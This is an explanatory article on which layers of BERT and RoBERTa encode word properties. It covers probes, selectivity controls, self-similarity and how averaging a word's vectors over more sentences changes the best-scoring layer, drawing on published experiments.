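# Which layers of BERT and RoBERTa carry information about word properties, and how averaging over contexts changes the answer

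## BERT, RoBERTa and the vectors they give a word

Researchers at Google released the language model BERT in 2018. A group from Facebook AI and the University of Washington released RoBERTa, a retrained version, a year later. Both models turn each word in a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that other programs can use to sort documents, answer questions or compare meanings. Unlike older methods such as word2vec, which stored one fixed vector per word, BERT and RoBERTa compute a word's vector anew each time the word appears. They do this in stages, and each stage produces its own vector for the word. Far larger models have since replaced them in most practical work, but researchers still study what information these two hold about words. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), for example, examined the large versions of both alongside eight newer models in *Where meaning lives*.

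### From a sentence to a stack of vectors

A tokenizer first cuts a sentence such as "she peeled the banana" into subwords, pieces that come from a fixed list. BERT's list has 30,000 entries, according to *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the model. Common words mostly stay whole, and rarer ones are split. In *Distributed word representations*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Potts gives the example of "kitten", which becomes "kit" and "##ten". The hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. How often words are split depends heavily on the language. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) found that the tokenizer of the multilingual BERT split about 14% of English words and 67% of Finnish ones.

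Suppose the tokenizer keeps "banana" whole. It also adds a marker at the start of the sentence and a separator at the end, so the four words become six items. Each item then gets an input embedding, which is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the subword, one for its position in the sequence and one for its text segment. These embeddings are layer 0. At this layer, the vector for "banana" contains no information from the other words in the sentence, but it still varies with position, so "banana" in fifth place has a different vector from "banana" in ninth place.

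Each layer computes a new vector for every item from the vectors of all the items one layer below. It first mixes those vectors by self-attention, using weights that depend on the vectors themselves, and then a small network transforms each item separately. After one layer, the vector for "banana" can already carry information about "peeled". The mixing draws equally on words to the left and to the right. The base versions of BERT and RoBERTa have 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. When Potts ran "the day broke" through the base BERT, the output was 13 grids, one for layer 0 and one for each of the 12 layers above it. Each grid held five vectors of 768 numbers, for the three words and two markers.

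Tikhomirova and Wulff write h_ℓ(w, c) for the vector of word w in context c at layer ℓ. If the word stays whole, this vector is one entry in the grid. "Kitten" is split into two pieces, so the researcher has to combine two entries to get its vector.

### How the two models learn

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT mainly by hiding words. They picked 15% of the subwords in a text at random and had the model predict them from the rest. They replaced 80% of the picked subwords with a blank marker and 10% with a random subword, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. They used this mixture because the blank marker never appears when people later use the model, and they did not want BERT to depend on it. If the hidden word in "she peeled the banana" is "banana", the model uses the top-layer vector at the blank to compute a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's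 weights so that "banana" gets a higher probability next time.

BERT had a second training task, next-sentence prediction. It received two stretches of text and had to predict whether the second followed the first, which was true half the time.

Both tasks measure prediction error at the top layer. No layer is trained directly to represent properties such as a banana's colour or edibility. Any such information in a layer is a by-product of learning to make the two predictions, so finding it takes experiments.

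Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's architecture but changed how it was trained. The original BERT code chose which positions to mask before training. It made ten differently masked copies of the text and trained for 40 passes, using each copy four times. Liu and colleagues chose new positions on every pass. They dropped next-sentence prediction after finding that results without it were as good or slightly better. They also used bigger batches and ten times as much text, adding news, web pages and stories to BERT's books and Wikipedia. Their tokenizer builds subwords from bytes, so it can encode any string.

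| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Base version | 12 layers, 768 numbers per vector, 110 million parameters | 12 layers, 768 numbers, 125 million parameters |
| Large version | 24 layers, 1,024 numbers per vector, 340 million parameters | 24 layers, 1,024 numbers, 355 million parameters |
| Subword vocabulary | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Training text | 16 GB | 160 GB |
| Hidden positions | fixed before training | new on every pass |
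| Next-sentence prediction | yes | no |

Because the released models differ in all these ways at once, a difference between their word vectors does not by itself show what caused it.

### Words, occurrences and properties

A word type is the word as a dictionary lists it. An occurrence is one appearance of it in one sentence. (Many papers call an occurrence a "token", which is confusing because engineers also call subwords tokens.) BERT and RoBERTa give vectors to occurrences. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of "mouse", which can mean a rodent or a device. BERT might in effect keep one vector for each sense, or it might produce endlessly many, each specific to its sentence.

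Most data on word properties, however, describe types. The kinds that researchers use come from quite different places:

- Listed features come from asking people to write down what is true of a thing. For "banana" they might put "is yellow" or "is edible". Collections of such answers, and of ratings, go by the name of feature norms.
- Ratings put a number on a property, such as how concrete a word is or how pleasant (its valence).
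- Taxonomic classes record what sort of thing a word names. A banana is a fruit.
- Usage measures, frequency above all, come from counting words in text.

*Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings* (Turton, Vinson and Smith, 2020) uses a set of ratings that scores 535 words from 0 to 6 on each of 65 features. The raters saw each word without a sentence, and Turton and colleagues point out that the scores for "arm" fit the limb, not the weapon. The raters had therefore assumed one sense without saying so, whereas a vector from a sentence about arms sales reflects the other. To compare the vectors with the ratings, a researcher has to reduce a word's many occurrences to a single type-level vector.

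The properties are also correlated. Words that children learn early tend to be frequent, so a method that seems to detect age of acquisition may only be detecting frequency. Tikhomirova and Wulff used 58 measures, including ten of frequency and several of how fast people recognise a word.

### Two ways of reading a vector

A similarity test trains nothing. It takes pairs of words that people have rated for likeness and computes the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

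cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The test score is the rank correlation between the cosines and the human ratings, so only the order of the pairs matters. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, ran such tests on 4,917 word pairs. They wanted a method without trainable parts, so that their findings could not come from the method itself.

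A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of a word from its vector while the language model stays frozen. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates to predict, say, a concreteness rating. Researchers score a probe on words it was not trained on, using accuracy for classes and R² for ratings, where R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the probe accounts for.

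The two methods can disagree completely about the same vectors. Imagine a model with two coordinates:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| banana | (10, 1) |
| cherry | (−10, 1) |
| brick | (10, −1) |
| pebble | (−10, −1) |

The cosine of "banana" and "brick" is 0.98, and that of "banana" and "cherry" is −0.98. This model fails the similarity test because it puts a fruit next to a building material and opposite another fruit. A linear probe for edibility gives the large first coordinate a weight of zero, uses only the small one and classifies all four words correctly. Dividing the first coordinate by 100 loses no information, yet it swaps the two cosines. Cosine depends on the scale of each coordinate, and real BERT and RoBERTa vectors have a few coordinates with unusually large values, called outlier dimensions.

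Probes can miss properties too. A linear probe could not learn a property that held of "banana" and "pebble" but not of "cherry" and "brick", because no straight line separates those two pairs. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a probe with at least one hidden layer, could learn it. That extra power is useful, but it also causes problems for probing.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible enough probe can learn almost anything from vectors that only differ from word to word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that can tag "walk" as a verb because it has learned to match the vector of "walk" with the label "verb", without picking up anything about the word's role in the sentence.

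Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word type one of the 45 tags at random and used that tag for all the word's occurrences. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On vectors from ELMo, a contextual model that came before BERT, a linear probe and an MLP were almost equally accurate on real tags, at 97.2% and 97.3%. On random tags, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the MLP 92.8%, so their selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5.

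The same correction can change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher on the second, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe was using it.

Selectivity is now routinely reported, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents it as the baseline for probes, but it needs careful interpretation. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, including BERT, for a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection. Probes found the base form with high accuracy in early layers, yet selectivity was near zero at every depth, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection. Li and Subramani take the near-zero figure as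 a sign of surface correlations, but the written word almost entirely determines both the base form and the control task's random labels, so a probe that recognises words will do well on both tasks. Subtracting one accuracy from the other would therefore give a selectivity near zero even if the model's vectors identified each word perfectly.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the design more generally, because the best possible solution to a control task is pure memorisation, so control tasks are not much like language tasks. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that other tests had shown to be the most selective still reached 74.48% on random tags, and would have ranked last by selectivity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead count how many bits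 it takes to transmit the labels given the vectors, a measure that takes the probe's complexity into account.

With type-level vectors, each word has one vector and the test words are new to the probe, so memorising the training words does not help. To calculate selectivity, Tikhomirova and Wulff shuffled the ratings among the words, trained the same probe on them and subtracted its R² from the real one. The shuffled R² ranged from −0.01 down to −0.58, and a negative R² means that the predictions were worse than guessing the average every time. A real R² of 0.50 could therefore become a selectivity of 1.08. Because badly overfitting noise raises a layer's selectivity, the raw R² is useful alongside it, and Tikhomirova and Wulff report both.

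*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more targeted control, shuffling labels only among items at the same position in a chain of reasoning, so that position alone cannot explain the probe's success. Shuffling concreteness ratings only among words of similar frequency would similarly rule out frequency as the sole explanation.

### Decodable is not the same as used

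Even if a probe passes every control and predicts edibility from layer 5, BERT may not use edibility when it fills in a blank. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect a main limitation of probing, because the language model and the probe are trained separately and the probe's score does not show how the model uses its own vectors.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe reads by changing the vectors and measuring the effect. In an experiment that Belinkov reviews, Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the direction it relied on from the vectors, and repeated this with new probes. In the fruit-and-stone example, one round would be enough, because deleting the second coordinate makes the vectors for "banana" and "brick" identical. They then measured how much worse the language model had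 become at predicting words. Removing a property that probes could read very well did not always make the predictions much worse. Giulianelli and colleagues had earlier obtained a more hopeful result by using a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a model's vectors. The model got better on sentences built to test agreement, though its general performance hardly changed. Together, the two results mean that a model's use of a property has to be shown separately for each property. Most studies of word properties test only decoding, so their results show only what information a layer makes available.

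### Four choices

Anyone who wants to know what BERT holds about "banana" has to settle four things before there is a number to report.

A researcher can give the model the word alone, which produces an isolated vector, though Bommasani and colleagues note that the model was probably never trained on a word by itself. The researcher can also put the word into a fixed template, such as Tikhomirova and Wulff's "What is the meaning of the word [word]?" A third option, context averaging, is to collect real sentences containing the word and take the mean of its vectors. Tikhomirova and Wulff used 50 sentences, and Turton and colleagues used 250.

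**Subwords.** When a word is split into pieces, its vector can be the first piece's vector, the last piece's or the mean of them all. With multilingual BERT, Ács and colleagues got 33.0% accuracy on Finnish noun case from the first piece and 90.7% from the last. The choice matters much less in English. On the 65 rated features, Turton and colleagues' best-layer R² for base BERT was 0.657 with the first piece, 0.671 with the last and 0.667 with the mean.

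A study can use the vectors from one layer, try every layer and report the best, or average the vectors from several layers. This layer averaging is different from averaging a word's vectors over sentences.

**Readout.** This is the choice between a similarity test and a probe, and between one probe and another.

Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, counted 24 ways of extracting a word's vector, not including the choices of how many sentences to average and at which layer to stop. They tested the vectors on five tasks, computing with them directly in four and feeding them to a trained network in the fifth. The best extraction method differed from task to task.

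## How a word's vector changes from layer to layer

At layer 0, the vector for "banana" identifies little more than the word itself, but by layer 12 it also reflects context such as "she peeled the". The change is gradual because each transformer layer adds what it has computed to the vector it received, then rescales the sum. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. *SBERT-WK* (2020) compared each word's vectors at different layers of four BERT-based models and found cosines above 0.9 between neighbouring layers, with a larger change at the last layer. A cosine of 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees, so four turns of that size in the same direction would still leave a vector more than 90 degrees from where it started.

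In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested how much of the original word can be recovered from each layer's vectors. They ran 21,723 subwords through base BERT, trained a mapping from each layer's vectors back to the input embeddings, and checked whether the nearest input embedding in the same text was the right one. It usually was, though less often in later layers. The test is fairly easy, since the mapping only has to distinguish "banana" from a few dozen other items in the same text. The researchers also used gradients to estimate how much each input item contributed to a vector. The word's own contribution shrank steadily with depth but usually remained the largest, and most of the rest came from nearby words.

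### Why predicting hidden words has this effect

In the masked-word task, a blank starts with no information about the missing word, so the model has to get all of it from the neighbouring words. The neighbours' vectors therefore have to support predictions at their own positions and also supply information to other positions.

The model needs context for visible words too, because nothing marks which of the picked subwords are unchanged and which are random replacements. If a picked position contains a word rather than a mask, copying that word to the output would be right only about half the time. The model does better by gathering evidence from the sentence and then predicting the word that belongs there.

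Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained six-layer transformers on the same text with different objectives. They took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent subwords, sorted each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much a vector's cluster revealed about the input subword. In the masked-word model, this information fell through the lower layers and recovered in the top two, while in a model that predicted the next word it fell without recovering.

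The recovery comes from the model's prediction of the original word. At positions where a random subword had replaced the original, information about the replacement fell with depth while information about the original rose. In an unaltered sentence, the input word and the word to be predicted are the same, so information about that word appears to fall and then recover.

These models had half as many layers as base BERT and were trained on far less text, so their layer numbers do not carry over to it. BERT itself shows a hint of the same upturn. In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) trained probes to detect which words a sentence contained. Accuracy fell from 69.8% at layer 4 to 42.8% at layer 11, then rose to 49.1% at layer 12. But they probed the vector of the marker at the start of the sentence, which has to summarise the whole sentence,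 so the result is only weak evidence about the vector of any one word.

### Self-similarity

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vector varies between sentences. A word's self-similarity at layer ℓ is the average cosine between its vectors in n different contexts:

SelfSim_ℓ(w) = 1/(n² − n) · Σ_j Σ_{k≠j} cos(h_ℓ(w, c_j), h_ℓ(w, c_k))

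If "banana" appears in three sentences and the three pairs of its vectors have cosines of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its self-similarity is their average, 0.7. If a model gave the word the same vector in every sentence, its self-similarity would be 1.

Raw self-similarity can mislead because BERT's vectors all point partly in the same direction, so even unrelated words have a positive cosine. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average cosine between randomly chosen words at the same layer. If that baseline were 0.3, the self-similarity of "banana" would drop from 0.7 to 0.4. The correction matters more at some layers than at others. *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (2022) found that in BERT's higher layers, cosines between occurrences of the same word fall while cosines between different words rise.

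In the 12-layer BERT, adjusted self-similarity fell with depth, almost monotonically according to a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab. The vectors of words in the same sentence also grew less alike in the upper layers, except at layer 12, but stayed more alike than those of random pairs of words. So the mixing does not simply merge "peeled" and "banana" into one vector for the whole sentence.

Some of the lowest scores belonged to words such as "the" and "of", which have few senses but appear in all kinds of contexts. Ethayarajh concluded that the variation comes more from variety of context than from number of senses. Number of senses does seem to matter too. In *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021) compared 418 words that have one sense with 418 that have several, using ten sentences for each word. The one-sense words had higher self-similarity at every layer of BERT,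 even when all ten sentences for a many-sense word used it in the same sense. They suggest that the many-sense words appeared in more varied contexts in BERT's training data, which would make the two explanations similar. Self-similarity is a cosine measure, so outlier dimensions can lower it without any change in meaning.

### How much a single vector can explain

Ethayarajh also estimated how well one fixed vector could stand in for all of a word's contextual vectors. Put those vectors side by side in a matrix, and let σ₁, σ₂ and so on be its singular values, largest first. The maximum explainable variance is

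MEV_ℓ(w) = σ₁² / Σ_i σ_i²

In every layer of BERT, on average less than 5% of the total squared length of a word's vectors lay along the best single direction, with or without a correction for the baseline. Ethayarajh took this to mean that a static vector would be a poor replacement for contextual ones, and that BERT does not just assign each word one of a few sense vectors.

The figure does not fit the formula as written. Suppose a word's vectors all have the same length and an average cosine of 0.5. The direction of their mean then accounts for at least half of the squared length, so the share cannot be below 50%. A share under 5% is possible only if the calculation first subtracts the word's mean vector and looks at what is left. (Even then it takes more than 20 occurrences. Five vectors vary around their mean in at most four directions, so the largest share is at least a quarter.)

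On that reading, a word's vectors scatter in many directions, and no single axis, such as rodent against device for "mouse", accounts for much of the scatter. The mean vector may still be a good summary of the word, since averaging over many sentences would cancel much of the scatter.

Ethayarajh's follow-up suggests that one vector per word can hold a good deal of information. The table gives scores for vectors made from the first principal component (the main direction) of a word's contextual vectors at four layers of BERT. GloVe and FastText are older methods that store one vector per word.

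| Vectors | SimLex-999 (similarity) | WordSim-353 (similarity) | Google (analogies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.194 | 0.339 | 0.189 |
| FastText | 0.239 | 0.432 | 0.203 |
| BERT, layer 1 | 0.315 | 0.394 | 0.236 |
| BERT, layer 2 | 0.320 | 0.383 | 0.230 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.221 | 0.319 | 0.175 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.233 | 0.325 | 0.184 |

The two lowest layers did better than the two highest on all three tests, as one would expect if less variable layers make better type-level vectors.

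### Do early layers "store" the word?

Li and Subramani trained probes to predict a word's base form, or lexeme, and its inflection in 19 English models, including both sizes of BERT but not RoBERTa. Their results seem at first to support the same conclusion. A linear probe's accuracy for the lexeme started between 0.8 and 1.0 and declined with depth, most steeply in the group made up of the two BERTs and DeBERTa, a related model. Accuracy for inflection stayed near 0.9 to 1.0 throughout.

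Because selectivity for lexemes is near zero, the probe results do not clearly show that early layers store the word and later layers discard it while keeping its grammar. An early-layer probe can succeed by learning the answers for "walk" and "walked" separately, so its accuracy does not show that the vector represents what the two forms share, which is what storing a lexeme would ordinarily mean. Training a probe on "walk" and testing it on "walked" would test this more directly.

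If lexeme accuracy falls with depth while the gap between accuracy on real and random labels stays near zero, accuracy on the random labels must be falling too. So written forms become harder for a probe to tell apart in deeper layers.

Li and Subramani offer two mundane explanations for the contrast with inflection. There are far more lexemes than inflectional categories, which makes the lexeme task harder, and most of the remaining errors involve rare words, for which a probe has few examples. Neither the number of classes nor a word's frequency changes between layers, so these factors cannot cause a decline by themselves. But they could make lexeme accuracy much more sensitive to a slight blurring of the vectors, and so exaggerate the contrast.

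In another of their comparisons, probes on the output of the attention step alone found the lexeme with an accuracy of about 0.2 to 0.4 in the middle layers, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for the full residual stream. These figures are averages over BERT and newer models. The gap suggests that attention mostly brings in context, and that the word's identity lasts because each layer adds that context to the existing vector instead of replacing it.

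### The pipeline account

Two studies in 2019 described BERT's layers more tidily, with surface features at the bottom, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Many later papers repeated this description. The name "pipeline" for this order comes from older language software, which tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out who did what to whom.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, probed BERT on eight labelling tasks and estimated in two ways which layers matter for each task. First, they trained a probe on a weighted sum of all the layers and used the learned weights to average the layer numbers. Second, they gave probes layers 0 to ℓ, for increasing ℓ, and recorded how much each added layer improved the score. Both methods placed parts of speech earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles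 and finally coreference, meaning which expressions refer to the same thing.

The two measures gave the same order but placed the tasks at different layers. For many tasks in the 24-layer BERT, the biggest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow cues. They also found that syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread over nearly all of them. The order held only on average. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, then as an organisation (the sports team) after labelling it as the thing being "smoked".

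Jawahar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from ten tasks on the 12-layer BERT. Their scores, all percentages, support it less well than their summary suggests:

| Task | Their category | Best layer | Accuracy there | Accuracy at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 |
| Which words are present | surface | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | syntactic | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 |
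| Main phrases of the sentence | syntactic | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| Disturbed word order | syntactic | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Number of the subject | semantic | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
| Number of the object | semantic | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| Tense | semantic | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Swapped clauses | semantic | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| A noun or verb replaced at random | semantic | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 |

The surface tasks peak early, but the syntactic and semantic tasks peak in almost the same range of layers, and only one semantic task peaks in the last layer. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, calls the conclusion surprising for this reason, but it reports wide agreement that syntax is most prominent in the middle layers.

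The later paper *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found that information for even a single task is spread over several parts of the network. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found no steady move from wording to meaning in much newer models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Token identity was easiest to read in the earliest layers, hardest around the middle and partly readable again later. Performance on several tests of sentence meaning dipped over much the same middle layers, so the loss of surface information there did not bring an immediate gain in meaning. Most of these models were trained to predict the next word, so BERT may not follow the same curve, but the result is another reason not to treat depth as a scale from form to meaning.

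### A puzzle about general properties

None of the tasks in the 2019 studies tests a lasting property of a word, such as whether a banana is edible. The "semantic" tasks in those studies mostly cover tense, number and the roles that words play in a sentence. Many probes predict lasting properties better from middle or later layers than from early ones. This seems surprising, because bananas are edible whatever the sentence, and the vector for "banana" varies least between sentences in the early layers, where probes also identify the word most easily.

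A linear probe can still read a property from a word's vectors when their self-similarity is low. In the earlier two-coordinate model, where the small second coordinate marks edibility, "banana" could be (10, 1) in one sentence and (−10, 1) in another. The cosine would be −0.98, but the second coordinate is the same in both vectors, so a linear probe would classify both correctly. Edibility could therefore remain readable in a late layer despite the variation. It is harder to explain why a probe would find edibility more easily there than at layer 0, where the vector already identifies the word.

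## What averaging over many sentences does to a word vector

Averaging a word's vectors over many sentences removes much of the variation caused by context. That variation is larger at some layers than at others, so the number of sentences averaged can affect which layer looks best.

### The procedure

To make a vector for "kitten", an example from Potts, a researcher collects sentences such as "The kitten yawned" and "Where is my kitten?" and runs each one through the model. For each sentence, the researcher combines the layer-ℓ vectors of "kit" and "##ten" into a single contextual vector h_ℓ(w, c). The type-level vector is the mean of these over n sentences:

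h̄_ℓ(w) = (1/n) · Σ_i h_ℓ(w, c_i)

The number of sentences averaged per word varies a lot between studies. *A Psycholinguistic Analysis of BERT's Representations of Compounds* (2023) used up to 100 Wikipedia sentences per word and compared the result with isolated vectors, which are computed from the word without a sentence. BERT adds a start marker and a separator even to a single word, so researchers also have to choose whether to include the vectors of these markers in the mean.

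### Combining the subwords

If a word's vector is the mean over both its subwords and its sentences, the order of averaging makes no difference, because a word such as "kitten" splits the same way in every sentence. But collecting more sentences does not correct for a bad choice of subword. BERT's tokenizer splits "hitchhiking" into "hitch", "##hi" and "##king", so a researcher who keeps only the last piece gets an average of "##king" vectors, no matter how many sentences they collect.

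To get one vector for a word split into pieces, Bommasani and colleagues tried the last piece's vector, the mean over the pieces, and the minimum and maximum of each coordinate, and found that the mean agreed best with human similarity ratings. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content of Contextualized Word Representations*, also found that the mean worked best, though they compared it with different alternatives. They averaged each word's vectors over ten sentences and compared the cosines between words with a similarity measure computed from WordNet, a hand-built database of word senses. For pairs of one-sense nouns that were both split into pieces, the correlation in base BERT was 0.43 with the plain mean, 0.40 when longer pieces got more weight, and 0.26 with the longest piece alone.

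For grammar in other languages, averaging a word's pieces is a less obvious choice. Ács and colleagues found that on Finnish noun case, the last piece gave up to eight times the accuracy of the first in the lower layers. The gap narrowed in higher layers, probably because attention passes information between the pieces. When a small network learned how to weight the pieces, it gave the last one the most weight in more than 80% of words. These results make sense because Finnish marks case with endings, but they are weak evidence about properties of meaning, such as whether a banana is edible.

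Whether a word is split into pieces also affects which layer represents it best. In most of the word groups that Garí Soler and colleagues tested (nouns with several senses were the exception), split words did worse than whole words in early layers but improved faster with depth. They suggest that a piece such as "##king" appears in many words, so it takes several layers of context to identify the word it belongs to. A word list with many rare, split words may therefore favour later layers for reasons largely unrelated to the property under study.

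### What averaging removes and what it keeps

Any contextual vector can be written as a mean for the word plus a deviation for the sentence:

h_ℓ(w, c) = μ_ℓ(w) + δ_ℓ(w, c)

μ_ℓ(w) is the average of the word's vectors over all the sentences in the corpus that contain it, so the deviations average to zero by definition. The mean of n sampled vectors is μ_ℓ(w) plus an error, which is the mean of their n deviations. Let σ² be the average squared length of a deviation. If the researcher samples the sentences independently, the expected squared length of the error is σ²/n. Going from 5 sentences to 50 divides this by ten, which makes the typical error about a third as long.

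Averaging preserves whatever the sampled sentences have in common. If they all come from Wikipedia, μ_ℓ(w) includes the effects of encyclopedic style, and adding more Wikipedia sentences will not remove them. Averaging also preserves the common direction that gives unrelated words a positive cosine similarity.

Partial overlap between sentences also limits what averaging can do. Ten sentences from one article about banana exports have a topic in common, so their deviations point partly the same way. If the average correlation between deviations is ρ, the leftover error is

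σ² · (1/n + ρ · (1 − 1/n))

With ρ = 0.02, which looks negligible, 500 sentences leave about as much error as 45 independent ones would.

Self-similarity, the average cosine between a word's vectors in different sentences, gives a rough idea of how many sentences a layer needs. Suppose all vectors have length 1, the average self-similarity is s, and the average cosine between random words is b. The part of μ_ℓ(w) that distinguishes one word from another then has an average squared length of s − b, and the deviations have 1 − s. The ratio of signal to context variance is

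r = (s − b) / (1 − s)

With the earlier values for "banana", s = 0.7 and b = 0.3, r is about 1.3. Self-similarity falls with depth in BERT, so r should usually be lower in later layers, and those layers should require more sentences.

The ratio also differs between words. In a case study of BERT, *Lost in Context* (2022) listed "petitioner" among the words with the most stable vectors and "bear", which had 12 senses in its data, among the least stable. Averaging over ten sentences may therefore be plenty for "petitioner" but far too few for "bear".

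### An invented example

Suppose a layer's score on some test is

score = q · √( r / (r + 1/n) )

where q is the score the layer would reach with unlimited sentences. This is the standard formula for how measurement noise weakens a correlation. Give an early layer q = 0.50 and r = 1, and a late layer q = 0.55 and r = 0.05. All four numbers are invented. The late layer has slightly more to offer, but its vectors vary far more between sentences.

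| Sentences per word | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The two layers perform equally well at about 90 sentences per word. Using the same model, words and test, a researcher who averaged over 50 sentences per word would report that the early layer is better, and one who averaged over 500 would report that it is worse.

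The late layer, with an r of 0.05, is an extreme case. The value of r can be much lower for one property than for the whole vector if that property accounts for only a small part of the differences between words and context disturbs the directions that encode it. If r described the whole vector, a value of 0.05 would require a self-similarity less than 0.05 above the baseline.

### Bommasani and colleagues' experiment

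Bommasani and colleagues varied the number of sentences they averaged over. They took sentences from English Wikipedia and built averaged vectors for the 2,005 words in four sets of rated word pairs. RG65 has 65 pairs of nouns. The ratings in WS353 measure relatedness more loosely, so "coffee" and "cup" could score well. The ratings in SimLex-999 measure strict similarity, and those in SimVerb-3500 do the same for verbs. The researchers ran the similarity test on each set at every layer.

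Averaged vectors clearly beat isolated ones. Garí Soler and colleagues found the same with only ten sentences per word. For pairs of less frequent nouns that have several senses and that BERT doesn't split into pieces, the correlation was 0.14 for isolated words, which give the model no context for choosing among the senses, and 0.36 with ten sentences. For comparable pairs of one-sense nouns, it rose from 0.37 to 0.52.

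Bommasani and colleagues tried combining a word's vectors from different sentences by taking the mean, minimum, or maximum of each coordinate, and the mean worked best. One likely reason is that the maximum tends to keep growing as sentences are added. If deviations in a coordinate follow a normal distribution, the largest of 5 is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, the largest of 50 is 2.2 above, and the largest of 500 is 3.0 above. Words with more sentences would therefore tend to get larger values regardless of their meaning.

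The table gives the scores for the mean, with the best layer in brackets. N is the total number of sentences across all words, and the next column shows N divided by 2,005.

| Model | N | Average per word | RG65 | WS353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | | | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.442 | 0.364 |
| GloVe | | | 0.687 | 0.607 | 0.371 | 0.227 |
| BERT-base | 10,000 | 5 | 0.517 (1) | 0.683 (1) | 0.457 (1) | 0.304 (1) |
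| BERT-base | 100,000 | 50 | 0.698 (1) | 0.702 (1) | 0.501 (3) | 0.349 (3) |
| BERT-base | 500,000 | 250 | 0.726 (2) | 0.704 (1) | 0.512 (3) | 0.385 (4) |
| BERT-base | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.724 (1) | 0.705 (1) | 0.513 (3) | 0.395 (4) |
| BERT-large | 100,000 | 50 | 0.775 (2) | 0.718 (6) | 0.504 (1) | 0.369 (9) |
| BERT-large | 500,000 | 250 | 0.764 (2) | 0.728 (6) | 0.512 (6) | 0.415 (10) |
| BERT-large | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.777 (2) | 0.730 (6) | 0.524 (15) | 0.428 (10) |

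When a word's vector is averaged over more sentences, scores mostly rise and the best layer tends to move later. The shift is clearest for BERT-large on SimLex-999, where the best layer moves from 1 to 6 to 15. On RG65 and WS353, it hardly moves. The other models in the study, including RoBERTa, showed the same general tendency.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of 13 or 25 layers separately for each test gives BERT an advantage in the comparison with word2vec and GloVe. They add that a single fixed layer still beats both older methods on all four tests. This is true of layers 1 and 6 of BERT-large at N = 500,000, but layer 1 of BERT-base scored 0.355 on SimVerb-3500, below word2vec's 0.364.

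The average number of sentences per word is misleading because Bommasani and colleagues drew sentences at random from those that contained any of the 2,005 words, so frequent words got many sentences and rare words few. If a word's frequency were inversely proportional to its rank, a common approximation, the most frequent word would get about 1,200 sentences at N = 10,000 and the middle word about one. Roughly a quarter of the words would get none. The researchers used the isolated vector for any word without a sentence, so the row for N = 10,000 probably describes a mixture of well-averaged vectors, single occurrences and isolated vectors.

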